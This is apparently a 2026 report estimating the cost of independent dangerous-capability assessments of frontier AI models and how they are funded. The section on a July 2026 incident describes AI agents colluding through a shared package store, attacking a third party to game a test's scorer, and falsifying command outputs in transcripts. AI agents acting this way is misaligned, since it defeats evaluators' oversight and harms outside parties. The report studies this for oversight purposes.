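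Anthropic scored protocols on a 96-point scale and counted 18 kinds of critical failure, any of which would have ruined the result. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and did significantly better than the six with only the internet. Ten people with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, while an earlier group with the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6. That gap may not mean the newer Opus was less helpful, since the earlier group had four days instead of three, and with so few people the difference could be chance.

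Reflection's trial, a starker example, tested whether its Beam model would help novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3. One participant with Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score. If the 20 participants were split evenly, the other nine in that group scored about ten points combined. *Beam Model Technical Report* treats the score as an outlier and concludes that neither model offers material help to novices. The score could equally be the most important observation in the trial, because a single capable user is enough to cause harm. A trial of 20 people can't show whether one novice in ten would do that well with a model or whether this person would have done well anyway.

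Another way to save money is to ask people how much the model helped. For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without it. Mowshowitz doubts that this method will catch a dangerous jump in advance. Active Site's surveys also give reason for doubt. Over the eight weeks, people without models became more convinced that one would have helped, while those with models became less convinced that theirs did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

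Properly testing whether a model helps experts would cost more than testing whether it helps novices. The open question in Anthropic's policy is whether a model could replace rare experts in developing a novel weapon. METR expects trials of this to be substantially harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define. Paying experts would also add to the cost. If Active Site had paid its participants $119 an hour, their time alone would have cost $2.7 million.

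### Results arrive after the model has been replaced

Active Site ran its sessions from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Hong and colleagues published the results on February 18, 2026, almost eight months after the first session. Four frontier models came out during the sessions. Active Site added GPT-5 when OpenAI released it on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, so participants had Opus 4.1 for less than a week.

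Releases have not slowed down. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). The system card for Fable 5.1 is dated 12 weeks later, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* followed 10 weeks after that. At this pace, by the time an eight-month trial produced results, the model it tested would be about three versions old. A three-day paper trial can fit between training and release, which is probably why developers' system cards include that kind.

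The delay matters more if newer models differ from older ones in how much they help people, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found signs that they do. The researchers, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed Active Site's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see why people with models had failed at one of the hardest tasks. The first step was choosing the right materials from a list, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people as getting this right, but only 12 of them finished the task, so clumsy laboratory work looked like the main obstacle.

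But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had started with the right materials and method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. A trial would still be needed to confirm this, since better advice at one step doesn't guarantee success at later ones.

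### Can an old trial anchor cheaper tests?

To address the delay, METR proposes running a trial about every six months, rather than for every release, and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model in between. At Active Site's price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, which companies could share. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that developers run uplift studies outside their normal testing schedule to check their assumptions about bottlenecks.

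Some evidence suggests this could work. The trial measured how often novices succeed without AI, which people had previously disagreed about. Its transcripts contain thousands of real questions from confused beginners, which evaluators can put to a new model for the price of the tokens. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial, five runs in which the model worked alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the 4.3 for people using it, so an agent may be a fair substitute for a participant, at least for written protocols.

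The case against estimating laboratory success from written scores starts with the gap between written and physical work that CSIS pointed out. An evaluator needs to know how the scores relate to laboratory success, and one trial with five successes in one group and four in the other provides little evidence of that. The relationship may also change with each generation of models. If the 2025 models failed mainly because of errors that newer ones avoid, a conversion based on 2025 results would make the newer models look safer than they are.

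Replaying old questions can show whether a model avoids a particular mistake, but not where the participant would have ended up, because someone who got a better answer in week two would have asked different questions in week three. In Active Site's trial, heavier use of models did not predict success at growing cells, so a test that measures only the quality of answers may miss whatever separates people who benefit from those who do not.

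Regular trials would help with some of this by providing more points of comparison. METR acknowledges that its proposal assumes a developer can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. A developer can do this when people use the model through its servers, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded the weights.

The spending did change expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They also judged that a fivefold effect in a future trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their agreement doesn't make the estimates accurate, and the same kinds of people had overestimated the success rates. But they have now said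 in advance how much a worrying result should raise their estimates of the risk, which makes the next trial easier to act on.

### Persuasion is much cheaper to test

Experiments on whether AI can change people's political views use the same basic design but cost a tiny fraction as much per person. Hong and colleagues cite one of the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for which Hackenburg and colleagues recruited almost 77,000 people online. Each participant rates their agreement with a statement before and after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes. The experiment needs no laboratory or expert graders, and everyone's answer is informative, whereas in Active Site's trial more than nine in ten people failed the main sequence.

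Persuasion experiments need many more people because the effects are small. Suppose views on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the evaluator wants to detect a two-point shift. The formula for scores gives about 3,500 people in each of two groups. Paying all 7,000 participants $15 an hour for 20 minutes would cost $35,000, about what Active Site spent on three people. An evaluator could recruit the participants in days and repeat the experiment for every new model.

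Persuasion is also easier to test safely, because the experiment can measure a change of opinion directly instead of using a harmless substitute. But the experiment measures only what people report just after a conversation. To find out whether the change lasts, researchers have to contact the same people weeks later and pay them again, and some won't reply.

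## What does a complete outside assessment cost?

The best public price for a complete piece of outside work comes from the investigation of a July 2026 incident. About 1,200 OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how to trick the test's scoring program.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings from six days of work at OpenAI. Two of them are from METR and one is from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. They studied why the agents behaved as they did, whereas a standard capability test would measure what the agents could do. METR (2026) estimates the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. In a proposal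 of October 14, METR said a rigorous two-month investigation would have cost more than $10 million.

### From $400,000 to $10 million

Spending $400,000 over six days works out to about $67,000 a day. Sixty days at that rate would cost $4 million, so METR's estimate implies spending at least two and a half times as fast. The gap is wider if the investigators kept using credits after they left OpenAI's offices. If they spent the $400,000 over three weeks, for example, 60 days at the same pace would cost only $1.1 million.

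Extra staff can't account for much of the difference. Ten people working full time for two months would cost about $410,000 at *TasteVal*'s rate of $119 an hour, so most of the $10 million would probably go to computing. The limits of the short investigation suggest what that computing would be used for.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that virtually all the data came from July 7 to 13. Yet OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. A longer investigation could have covered months of activity. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans for fixing the problem.

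The investigators were also limited to questions they could answer by reading transcripts. Transcripts can show that agents cheated, but finding out what in their training led them to cheat takes experiments. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of root causes. Investigators would presumably have to rerun the agents many times with different instructions, budgets or training, and each rerun of a 1,200-agent test would use a lot of computing power.

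OpenAI's own inquiry makes $10 million look plausible. By early August it had used 3 million GPU hours, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune's experts valued that computing at $4 million to $15 million, with a best guess of about $7 million. That guess works out to $2.33 per GPU hour, close to Hugging Face's H100 price of $2.50. OpenAI was also trying to establish how much damage the agents had done, so the two inquiries had different aims.

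### Reading cost more than the readers

The short investigation worked from about 1,300 transcripts and used roughly $300 of credits per transcript. Labour cost much less, about $17,000 for three people working eight-hour days for six days (144 hours at $119 an hour). Even if writing the report and working off site added four times as many hours, labour would have cost less than a quarter as much as the credits.

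Three people couldn't have read everything themselves, since even at 20 minutes per transcript they would have needed 18 working days, so they relied on AI. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their warning that this could weaken the investigation. The credits were for OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's technology was helping judge the behaviour of OpenAI's agents.

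The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. The agents had worked out how to appear to run one command while running another, and Greenblatt counts more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, with outputs falsified in this way. All the falsifications the investigators saw were tests that were easy to spot. But an evaluator who suspects subtler ones has to compare the transcripts with other records, which adds to the cost of reading them.

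Analysing an ordinary capability test this intensively would cost far more than running it. The worked example earlier, with 1,020 attempts on Claude Fable 5.2, cost $9,900 to $22,000 to run. Analysing the transcripts at $300 each would add about $306,000. Few capability tests need that much scrutiny, since many have an automatic check of success, but an assessment of whether a model deceives its overseers might need it.

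### A light check before release

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, 2026, involved much less work. Its main evidence was information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire about capabilities and safeguards, and an interview with one staff member (METR 2026). METR combined this with what it already knew about earlier models, mainly from its Frontier Risk Report.

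It then ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of API access, in which it could see the model's reasoning. One was the sunlight challenge from the Frontier Risk Report, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Another was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a third tested reasoning about concepts.

If two to five people worked on such a check for two to three weeks, their time would cost between $19,000 and $71,000 at $119 an hour. The number of people is a guess, but the publication dates suggest that METR didn't spend months on each model. METR's *Updates* page lists its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1. It had published one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

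A check this cheap depends on other, more expensive work. Anthropic had to produce the 212 scores, which would have cost $21,200 even at $100 per benchmark, though it would probably have wanted most of them anyway. METR had already spent months learning how to interpret such scores. An evaluator without that experience could send the same questionnaire but would have little to compare the answers with.

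The developer's choices about what to share also limit what a light check can find. If Anthropic had left out an important internal result, METR might not have known to ask for it. Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic's risk report relied on that document alone, so this weakness is greater there. The review cost about $14,000 if its three reviewers each spent a week on it.

### The labour in the Frontier Risk Report

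The Frontier Risk Report was a much larger project. It covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, 2026, according to METR. METR published the report on May 19, 13 weeks after that period began.

For the capability part alone, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, eight open-ended challenges, and information about how each company used agents. Its staff also collected incidents of misbehaviour, ran experiments on whether models' written reasoning could mislead a monitor, and tested models on four benchmarks without that reasoning. The companies supplied details of their models' architecture and monitoring. Much of this work is asking for information and weighing it, so lower token prices don't make it cheaper.

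If 8 to 20 people worked full time for those 13 weeks, they put in 4,160 to 10,400 hours, worth $495,000 to $1.24 million at $119 an hour. That is $124,000 to $309,000 for each of four companies. Computing would add $238,000 to $528,000 to the total if METR ran all six benchmarks on one model from each company and each run cost as much as the worked example. Some of the benchmarks probably cost less, but *MirrorCode* can cost far more.

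Under those assumptions, the whole report cost roughly $0.7 million to $1.8 million. The estimate depends most on the number of staff. Even eight full-time people would be too many if many of METR's researchers contributed for only a few weeks each. Preparation could also have started well before February, which would add staff time.

Cost estimates are firmer for testing a company's internal monitoring. A METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's, which would cost about $14,300 at $119 an hour. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research each spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, which would cost about $28,600 at that rate. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities. They were cheap because the monitoring already existed and nobody had to build a test. However large its budget, though, an evaluator needs the company's permission to do this work.

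Greater access also creates extra work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR then had to describe what was missing without revealing it, which takes staff time. Because of the redactions, a second evaluator who doubted the conclusions would have to get access and repeat much of the work.

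### Security and containment

An evaluator with access to unreleased models and company secrets is an attractive target for attackers. The theft of METR's credits, described earlier, began with a researcher running agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher's AI-written app had a flaw that switched off its login check, and for several days anyone on the internet could reach the app. The attackers asked an agent on the server for its access key.

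The thieves used $600,000 of credits in three weeks, or about $29,000 a day, which is less than half the daily spending of the Hugging Face investigation. A thief could therefore spend that much without standing out from an evaluator's normal work. METR says the warning signs looked ordinary because it was used to high token volumes and to many spurious errors when testing unreleased models.

In May, a group that seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, began probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing passwords. METR turned off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. This presumably delayed some of its research, and that delay would not appear in its security bills. During the same period, an independent researcher found a flaw that could have exposed unpublished results, and METR paid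 a bounty for the report.

Besides the hiring described earlier, METR paid a consultancy to check its findings and attack its systems, built a separate environment for public applications, and expanded its monitoring. It hasn't given a total cost. Two security staff at $119 an hour would cost about $495,000 a year. Adding a guess of $100,000 to $500,000 for consultants and software gives roughly $600,000 to $1 million.

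METR published about a dozen assessments, reviews and red-teaming exercises of companies' models or systems between March and early November 2026. A year's security costs divided equally among 12 of them come to $50,000 to $83,000 each. An evaluator that did only one assessment a year would have to recover the whole year's security costs from it.

To contain models, an evaluator has to examine every service that their sandboxes (isolated environments) share, as well as the sandboxes themselves. The OpenAI agents were in separate sandboxes, but all of them could reach the same internal store of software packages, and they used it as a message board.

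The cost of failure can justify a lot of this work. If an assessment had a 1% chance of causing an incident that took $7 million of computing to investigate, the expected loss would be $70,000, about the same as the assessment's share of the security budget. The 1% is illustrative, and the $70,000 excludes any damage to the victim.

### Three totals

The table combines these figures with the unit costs from earlier sections. The light check resembles METR's work on Mythos 5.1. The full assessment in one domain covers cyberattacks and takes 4 to 8 staff eight weeks. The largest assessment covers three domains, such as cyberattacks, biology and AI research, and adds a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

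| Cost | Light pre-release check | Full assessment, one domain | Three domains and an uplift trial | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's staff | $19,000 to $71,000 | $152,000 to $305,000 | $457,000 to $914,000 | Assumed |
| Model usage at list price | $10,000 to $22,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | $150,000 to $300,000 | Estimated |
| Share of test building and human baselines | $0 | $34,000 to $80,000 | $101,000 to $241,000 | Estimated |
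| Specialist red-teamers | $0 | $29,000 to $95,000 | $86,000 to $286,000 | Estimated |
| Share of security | $25,000 to $41,000 | $50,000 to $83,000 | $150,000 to $250,000 | Assumed |
| Laboratory uplift trial | $0 | $0 | $1.9 million | Reported |
| **Total** | **$54,000 to $134,000** | **$315,000 to $663,000** | **$2.8 million to $3.9 million** | **Mixed** |

The light check uses existing tests and includes half a share of security costs. Its model usage is that of one run of the worked example, which may be more than METR needed. Model usage for one domain includes that run, a small comparison of four scaffolds, and five attempts at each of 71 longer tasks with limits of 50 million to 100 million tokens. The test-building estimate assumes 100 tasks that each take 30 hours to make and eight hours to complete. It also assumes that three people are timed on every task and that the cost is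 spread over eight models. Red-teaming ranges from two specialists working for three weeks to ten working for two weeks.

Only the uplift trial has a reported total cost. The staff figures make up most of the single-domain column and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The per-company labour estimate for the Frontier Risk Report is in a similar range, but this is weak support because it also relies on a guess about staff numbers.

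Some choices would change the totals a lot:

- An evaluator that built its tests for a single model would pay $236,000 to $562,000 more in one domain, roughly doubling the cost.
- Serious unpublished software flaws for 20 tasks would add $1 million to $2 million at the prices Chris Canal quoted.
- Replacing the laboratory trial with a trial on paper would cut the largest total to between $1.0 million and $2.2 million, but nobody would then have tested whether a model helps people do the physical work.

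The last column also assumes that every domain costs as much to test as cyberattacks. Biology probably needs less computing but more expensive experts. One organisation may not have all the necessary skills. Anthropic says it is working with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR, and each additional organisation adds contracts and security to manage.

The totals exclude the cost of the developer's staff time for answering questions, setting up access and reviewing the text before publication. They also cover only assessments that go smoothly. The two-month investigation that METR had in mind would cost more than twice the largest total, because investigators would be trying to explain why something had gone wrong.

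### Compared with the cost of training

Developers keep the cost of training their newest models secret, so the table assumes two round figures for a training run, $100 million and $1 billion. It compares these with the upper end of each range above.

| Outside work | Cost | Share of a $100 million run | Share of a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light pre-release check | $134,000 | 0.13% | 0.01% |
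| Full assessment, one domain | $663,000 | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Three domains and an uplift trial | $3.9 million | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| METR's two-month investigation | over $10 million | over 10% | over 1% |

A developer that can pay for a $1 billion training run can afford any assessment in the table. The computing OpenAI used over a few weeks in its response to the Hugging Face incident was also probably worth more than the largest of these assessments. Cost alone is therefore a poor reason for a leading developer to refuse outside testing.

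The percentages are less informative about individual releases. A developer can make several models by training an existing one further, and the extra training may cost far less than the original run. If an update cost $20 million, a $3.9 million assessment would add almost 20% to its cost. That might justify only a light check of the update, if evaluators had already examined the original model thoroughly.

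Training costs also can't show how much testing is enough, because a model that cost little to train may be more dangerous than one that cost a lot. It is better to compare an assessment's cost with the harm it might prevent. If a $3.9 million assessment had a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster, it would be worth its price if the disaster would do more than $3.9 billion of damage. Nobody knows the true chance, but this calculation at least takes risk into account.

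Delay may cost a developer more than the assessment. If a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold in Illinois's audit law, expects a new model to raise its revenue by a tenth, each week of waiting would cost it about $1 million in sales. Holding the release for 13 weeks, the time METR spent on the Frontier Risk Report, would cost about $12.5 million. That is more than three times the largest total above, so the company has more to gain from a faster assessment than from a cheaper one.

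## Who pays for these assessments now?

Frontier developers probably pay for most dangerous capability testing, since they test their own models before anyone outside sees them. When an outside evaluator takes part, donors or taxpayers have often paid its staff while the developer provided free computing. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, in which it would pay a consultancy to evaluate its models. The expected spending is larger than the known budgets of the most prominent nonprofit and government evaluators.

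| Payer | What the money covers | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own testing teams | No public total | 2026 |
| Developers | Free credits for METR | Perhaps $1 million to $10 million a year at list price | 2026, rough estimate |
| Anthropic | Evaluation capacity, presumably including fees to Accenture | At least $200 million a year, expected | September 2026 |
| Accenture | Evaluation capacity | At least $200 million a year, expected | September 2026 |
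| METR's donors | METR's research and assessments | $71 million committed in six months | August 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI's research, data and computing | $26.1 million granted in 2026 | October 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research | One grant of $36 million | Reported September 2026 |
| UK taxpayers | The AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | 2025 |
| US taxpayers | The predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million a year | Fiscal year 2024 |
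| EU taxpayers | Technical help for the EU AI Office | About €9 million in total | 2025 tender |

These amounts can't simply be added together, because some are yearly budgets and others are promises that may cover several years. Most also pay for research unrelated to testing a particular model.

### What developers spend without an invoice

Frontier developers don't seem to publish what they spend on their own testing. At the $119 an hour used earlier, ten full-time specialists would cost about $2.5 million a year, and researchers at these companies often earn much more. Computing costs extra, and OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident alone used perhaps $7 million of it.

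Developers also cover some of outside evaluators' costs by donating credits. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided it with access and tokens. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the donations support more than tests of the donor's own models.

The credits cover a larger share of the bill for some kinds of work than for others. The table uses the cost estimates from the previous section and values credits at list price.

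| Work | Value of the computing | Share of the total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light pre-release check | $10,000 to $22,000 | 16% to 19% |
| Full assessment, one domain | $50,000 to $100,000 | 15% to 16% |
| Three domains and a laboratory trial | $150,000 to $300,000 | 5% to 8% |
| Six-day investigation at OpenAI | about $400,000 | 82% to 96% |

The last row counts only labour and credits. In an ordinary capability assessment, free credits cover a modest share of the cost, and whoever pays the staff bears most of it. Credits are most of the cost when an investigation uses AI to read thousands of pages of transcripts. A nonprofit with a few good researchers could afford the labour, but without the developer's credits it would have to find hundreds of thousands of dollars or have the AI read far less.

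There is no public yearly total for these donations, and the theft described earlier allows only a guess. The sum reported in The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026), spread over three weeks, is a rate of about $10 million a year, which didn't stand out from METR's normal use. If METR's own use runs at between a tenth of that rate and the full rate, its credits are worth $1 million to $10 million a year.

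Employees' time is a smaller donation. If six outside evaluators each took up five hours of employees' time a week, the developer would lose about $186,000 of labour a year at $119 an hour. The true cost could be higher because the employees who can give evaluators the most useful answers are often the ones building the next model.

### Anthropic hires Accenture

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) reports the largest sums. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment, and testing their safeguards.

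Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the two companies as committing the money, but Anthropic says only that they "expect to invest" it. An average of $200 million a year from each company would pay for about 50 of the largest assessments priced in the previous section. But "capacity" could include hiring, training and software, so the figure doesn't show how much testing Anthropic will get.

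Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic also said pooled or government money would be better, and that it was paying because neither source existed yet. In a pooled system, several developers would pay into one fund and someone else would presumably choose the evaluators. An evaluator that published an embarrassing report would then be less likely to lose its income.

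Anthropic is buying evaluations from Accenture, which is also one of its big customers and the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Unlike a donation, Accenture's $1 billion is money the company presumably hopes to earn back, by selling evaluations to other developers and to businesses that use AI. Its shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, so investors apparently expected a return. If Accenture recovers the money through fees, the cost will return to developers and eventually pass to their customers.

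Developers have already bought some outside testing on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, and a 2026 audit for OpenAI of the data in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors don't subsidise its clients. It puts any profit from developers' fees into its own work, mainly public research.

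### Who pays the evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators don't all work on the same terms. Six METR employees began working at Anthropic in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace. But METR doesn't accept funding from AI companies, so its donors pay the salaries. At $119 an hour, six full-time employees would cost about $1.5 million a year.

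OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

- Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI supplies models, training data, tools and computing.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
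- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is the fourth assessor.

Apollo's labour would cost about $495,000 at the same hourly rate. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Goodfire or Transluce for their work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If so, the cost of Goodfire's work is as much a research expense for OpenAI as a cost of outside assessment.

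| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluators | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, while Accenture also invests its own money | Access comparable to an employee's |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Equipment, workspace and internal tools |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear | Models, data, tools and computing |
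| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Some internal research resources |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | Some internal research resources |

An "embedded evaluator" can be a contractor paid by the developer or a guest paid by a charity. The second arrangement costs the developer very little. Anthropic gets six specialists and pays only for their desks, their computing and some of its employees' time.

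### Philanthropy

METR's supporters include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. On August 14, 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It plans to spend the money on risk assessments, incident investigations, evaluations of monitoring systems, and research into autonomous capabilities and AI that improves itself. If the commitments last two to three years, they are worth $24 million to $36 million a year.

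Epoch AI depends much more on one donor. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave it about $26.1 million in the first ten months of 2026. That is almost 98% of the donations of $70,000 or more that Epoch AI lists for the year. Most of it was a $22.7 million grant in October for general support, and another $2.7 million was for tracking data centres.

A $600,000 grant in July was unusual because it was specifically for computing, while most large grants fund an organisation as a whole. Evaluators can often get free tokens from developers, but if they don't want a favour from the company they are testing, someone has to pay for the computing. If each model on the *MirrorCode* leaderboard cost the $234,000 estimated earlier, the grant would cover about two and a half models.

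*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which supplied one of the three investigators at OpenAI, runs on a $36 million grant. Stan also reports that Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding depends on AI companies listing on the stock market. Once a company is listed, its shareholders can sell their shares and donate the proceeds. Some future donations for evaluating AI companies would then come from the sale of those companies' shares, even if no developer paid an evaluator directly.

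### Taxpayers

The UK government has the best-funded public evaluator. It announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI, and in 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year. Some of this money pays for research on safeguards and alignment. METR, a nonprofit in California, lists AISI among its supporters, so British taxpayers also fund part of METR's work.

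The American equivalent is much smaller. Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Both institutes rely on developers for access to models before release, so developers also subsidise government testing.

The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, buys much of its expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract to support the office's methods for assessing loss of control. Epoch AI lists the office as a client for technical consultations in 2026.

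These contracts give an evaluator income from neither developers nor donors. For now they are too small to replace either one.

### How the law assigns the cost

Legislators have mostly made developers pay. The Illinois law requires annual compliance audits from 2028, and the audited company hires the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. If such an audit needed four to eight people for eight weeks, the labour would cost $152,000 to $305,000 at $119 an hour, or at most 0.06% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. An audit firm could charge several times that, and the fee would still be a small share of the company's revenue.

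The EU's code of practice is closer to a requirement for capability testing. A developer that signs it must have qualified independent evaluators test a model that could pose systemic risks. The main exceptions are for a model that is about as safe as another that has already gone through the process, and for a developer that searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The code doesn't set a fee, but it does require developers to give some outside evaluators free access to their models after release, so some of the access that developers used to donate is becoming mandatory.

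If few evaluators are qualified, the exception for a failed search lets a developer comply without paying any of them, and the public gets no outside test. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, presumably at public expense.

At the federal level in the United States, companies' commitment to outside assessment is voluntary. Anthropic says companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

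Official estimates of these costs are hard to find. State fiscal notes usually count what a law will cost the state, so they can leave out the cost of an audit that a company pays for. The European Commission did estimate companies' costs when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. For a typical high-risk system costing €170,000, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. "High-risk" means uses such as screening job applicants, and the Commission made the estimate before legislators added rules for general-purpose models. The estimate is almost useless as a guide to frontier testing, because a full assessment of one dangerous capability costs $315,000 to $663,000, roughly 40 to 200 times as much as that verification.

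### Does developers' money compromise evaluators?

Critics doubt that outside evaluators are independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. He argues that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety work.

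Bak-Coleman objects to this structure, and he says the problem doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities behind an environmental inspector. He also applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. In his view, putting a charity between the investor and the evaluator doesn't remove the problem. The concern is simpler when a developer pays its evaluator directly. If Accenture criticised Anthropic too strongly, it could lose both a fee and a good relationship with an important supplier.

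Evaluators defend their independence mainly by pointing to their rules. METR's *Why donate?* says the organisation stays independent by relying on a wide range of donors, and that it refuses gifts made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. METR also says it discloses any conflicts it can't avoid. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that under METR's agreement with Anthropic, the company can't veto METR's conclusions, and METR can disclose when redactions have removed evidence that its findings depend on. METR's researchers have published vulnerabilities they found in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems, which is some evidence that free credits haven't stopped them from reporting problems.

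Paid evaluators have a defence too. Epoch AI asks for full editorial control over anything it publishes with a client. Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture's revenue was about $70 billion in 2025, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of it. An evaluator that employed no people who used to work for AI developers might be more independent, but it might also know the industry less well and be worse at noticing what a company had left out.

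Neither side has shown how much funding changes the results. Readers can't tell from METR's critical reports which questions an evaluator decided not to ask, or from a map of donors and former jobs whether anyone softened a finding. Accenture's size also offers limited reassurance, because the people doing the work are in Faculty, a much smaller business that could depend heavily on one client.

Refusing company money makes METR more independent, but it also means that METR's donors pay about $1.5 million a year for the team at Anthropic. If METR also refused free credits, an investigation like the one at OpenAI would add $400,000 in computing costs. If stock-market listings make AI companies' employees some of the largest donors to AI safety, METR's rule will exclude it from a growing share of the money. The rule doesn't obviously cover an employee's gift to a pooled fund whose managers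 then choose to support METR, which is the kind of indirect link that Bak-Coleman objects to.

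## Can evaluators keep up with the pace of model releases?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released about three times as many large models in 2026 as in 2024, while METR evaluated only three or four of each year's releases. A model counts as released on the date its company first gave it to outside users, even a selected few, and models released on the same day count once. The count covers only new general-purpose models. It excludes small and cheap versions, coding-only variants, models with downloadable weights and upgrades that kept the same name.

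| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Total | Evaluated by METR | Any published outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 | at least 4 |
| 2025 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 4 | at least 6 |
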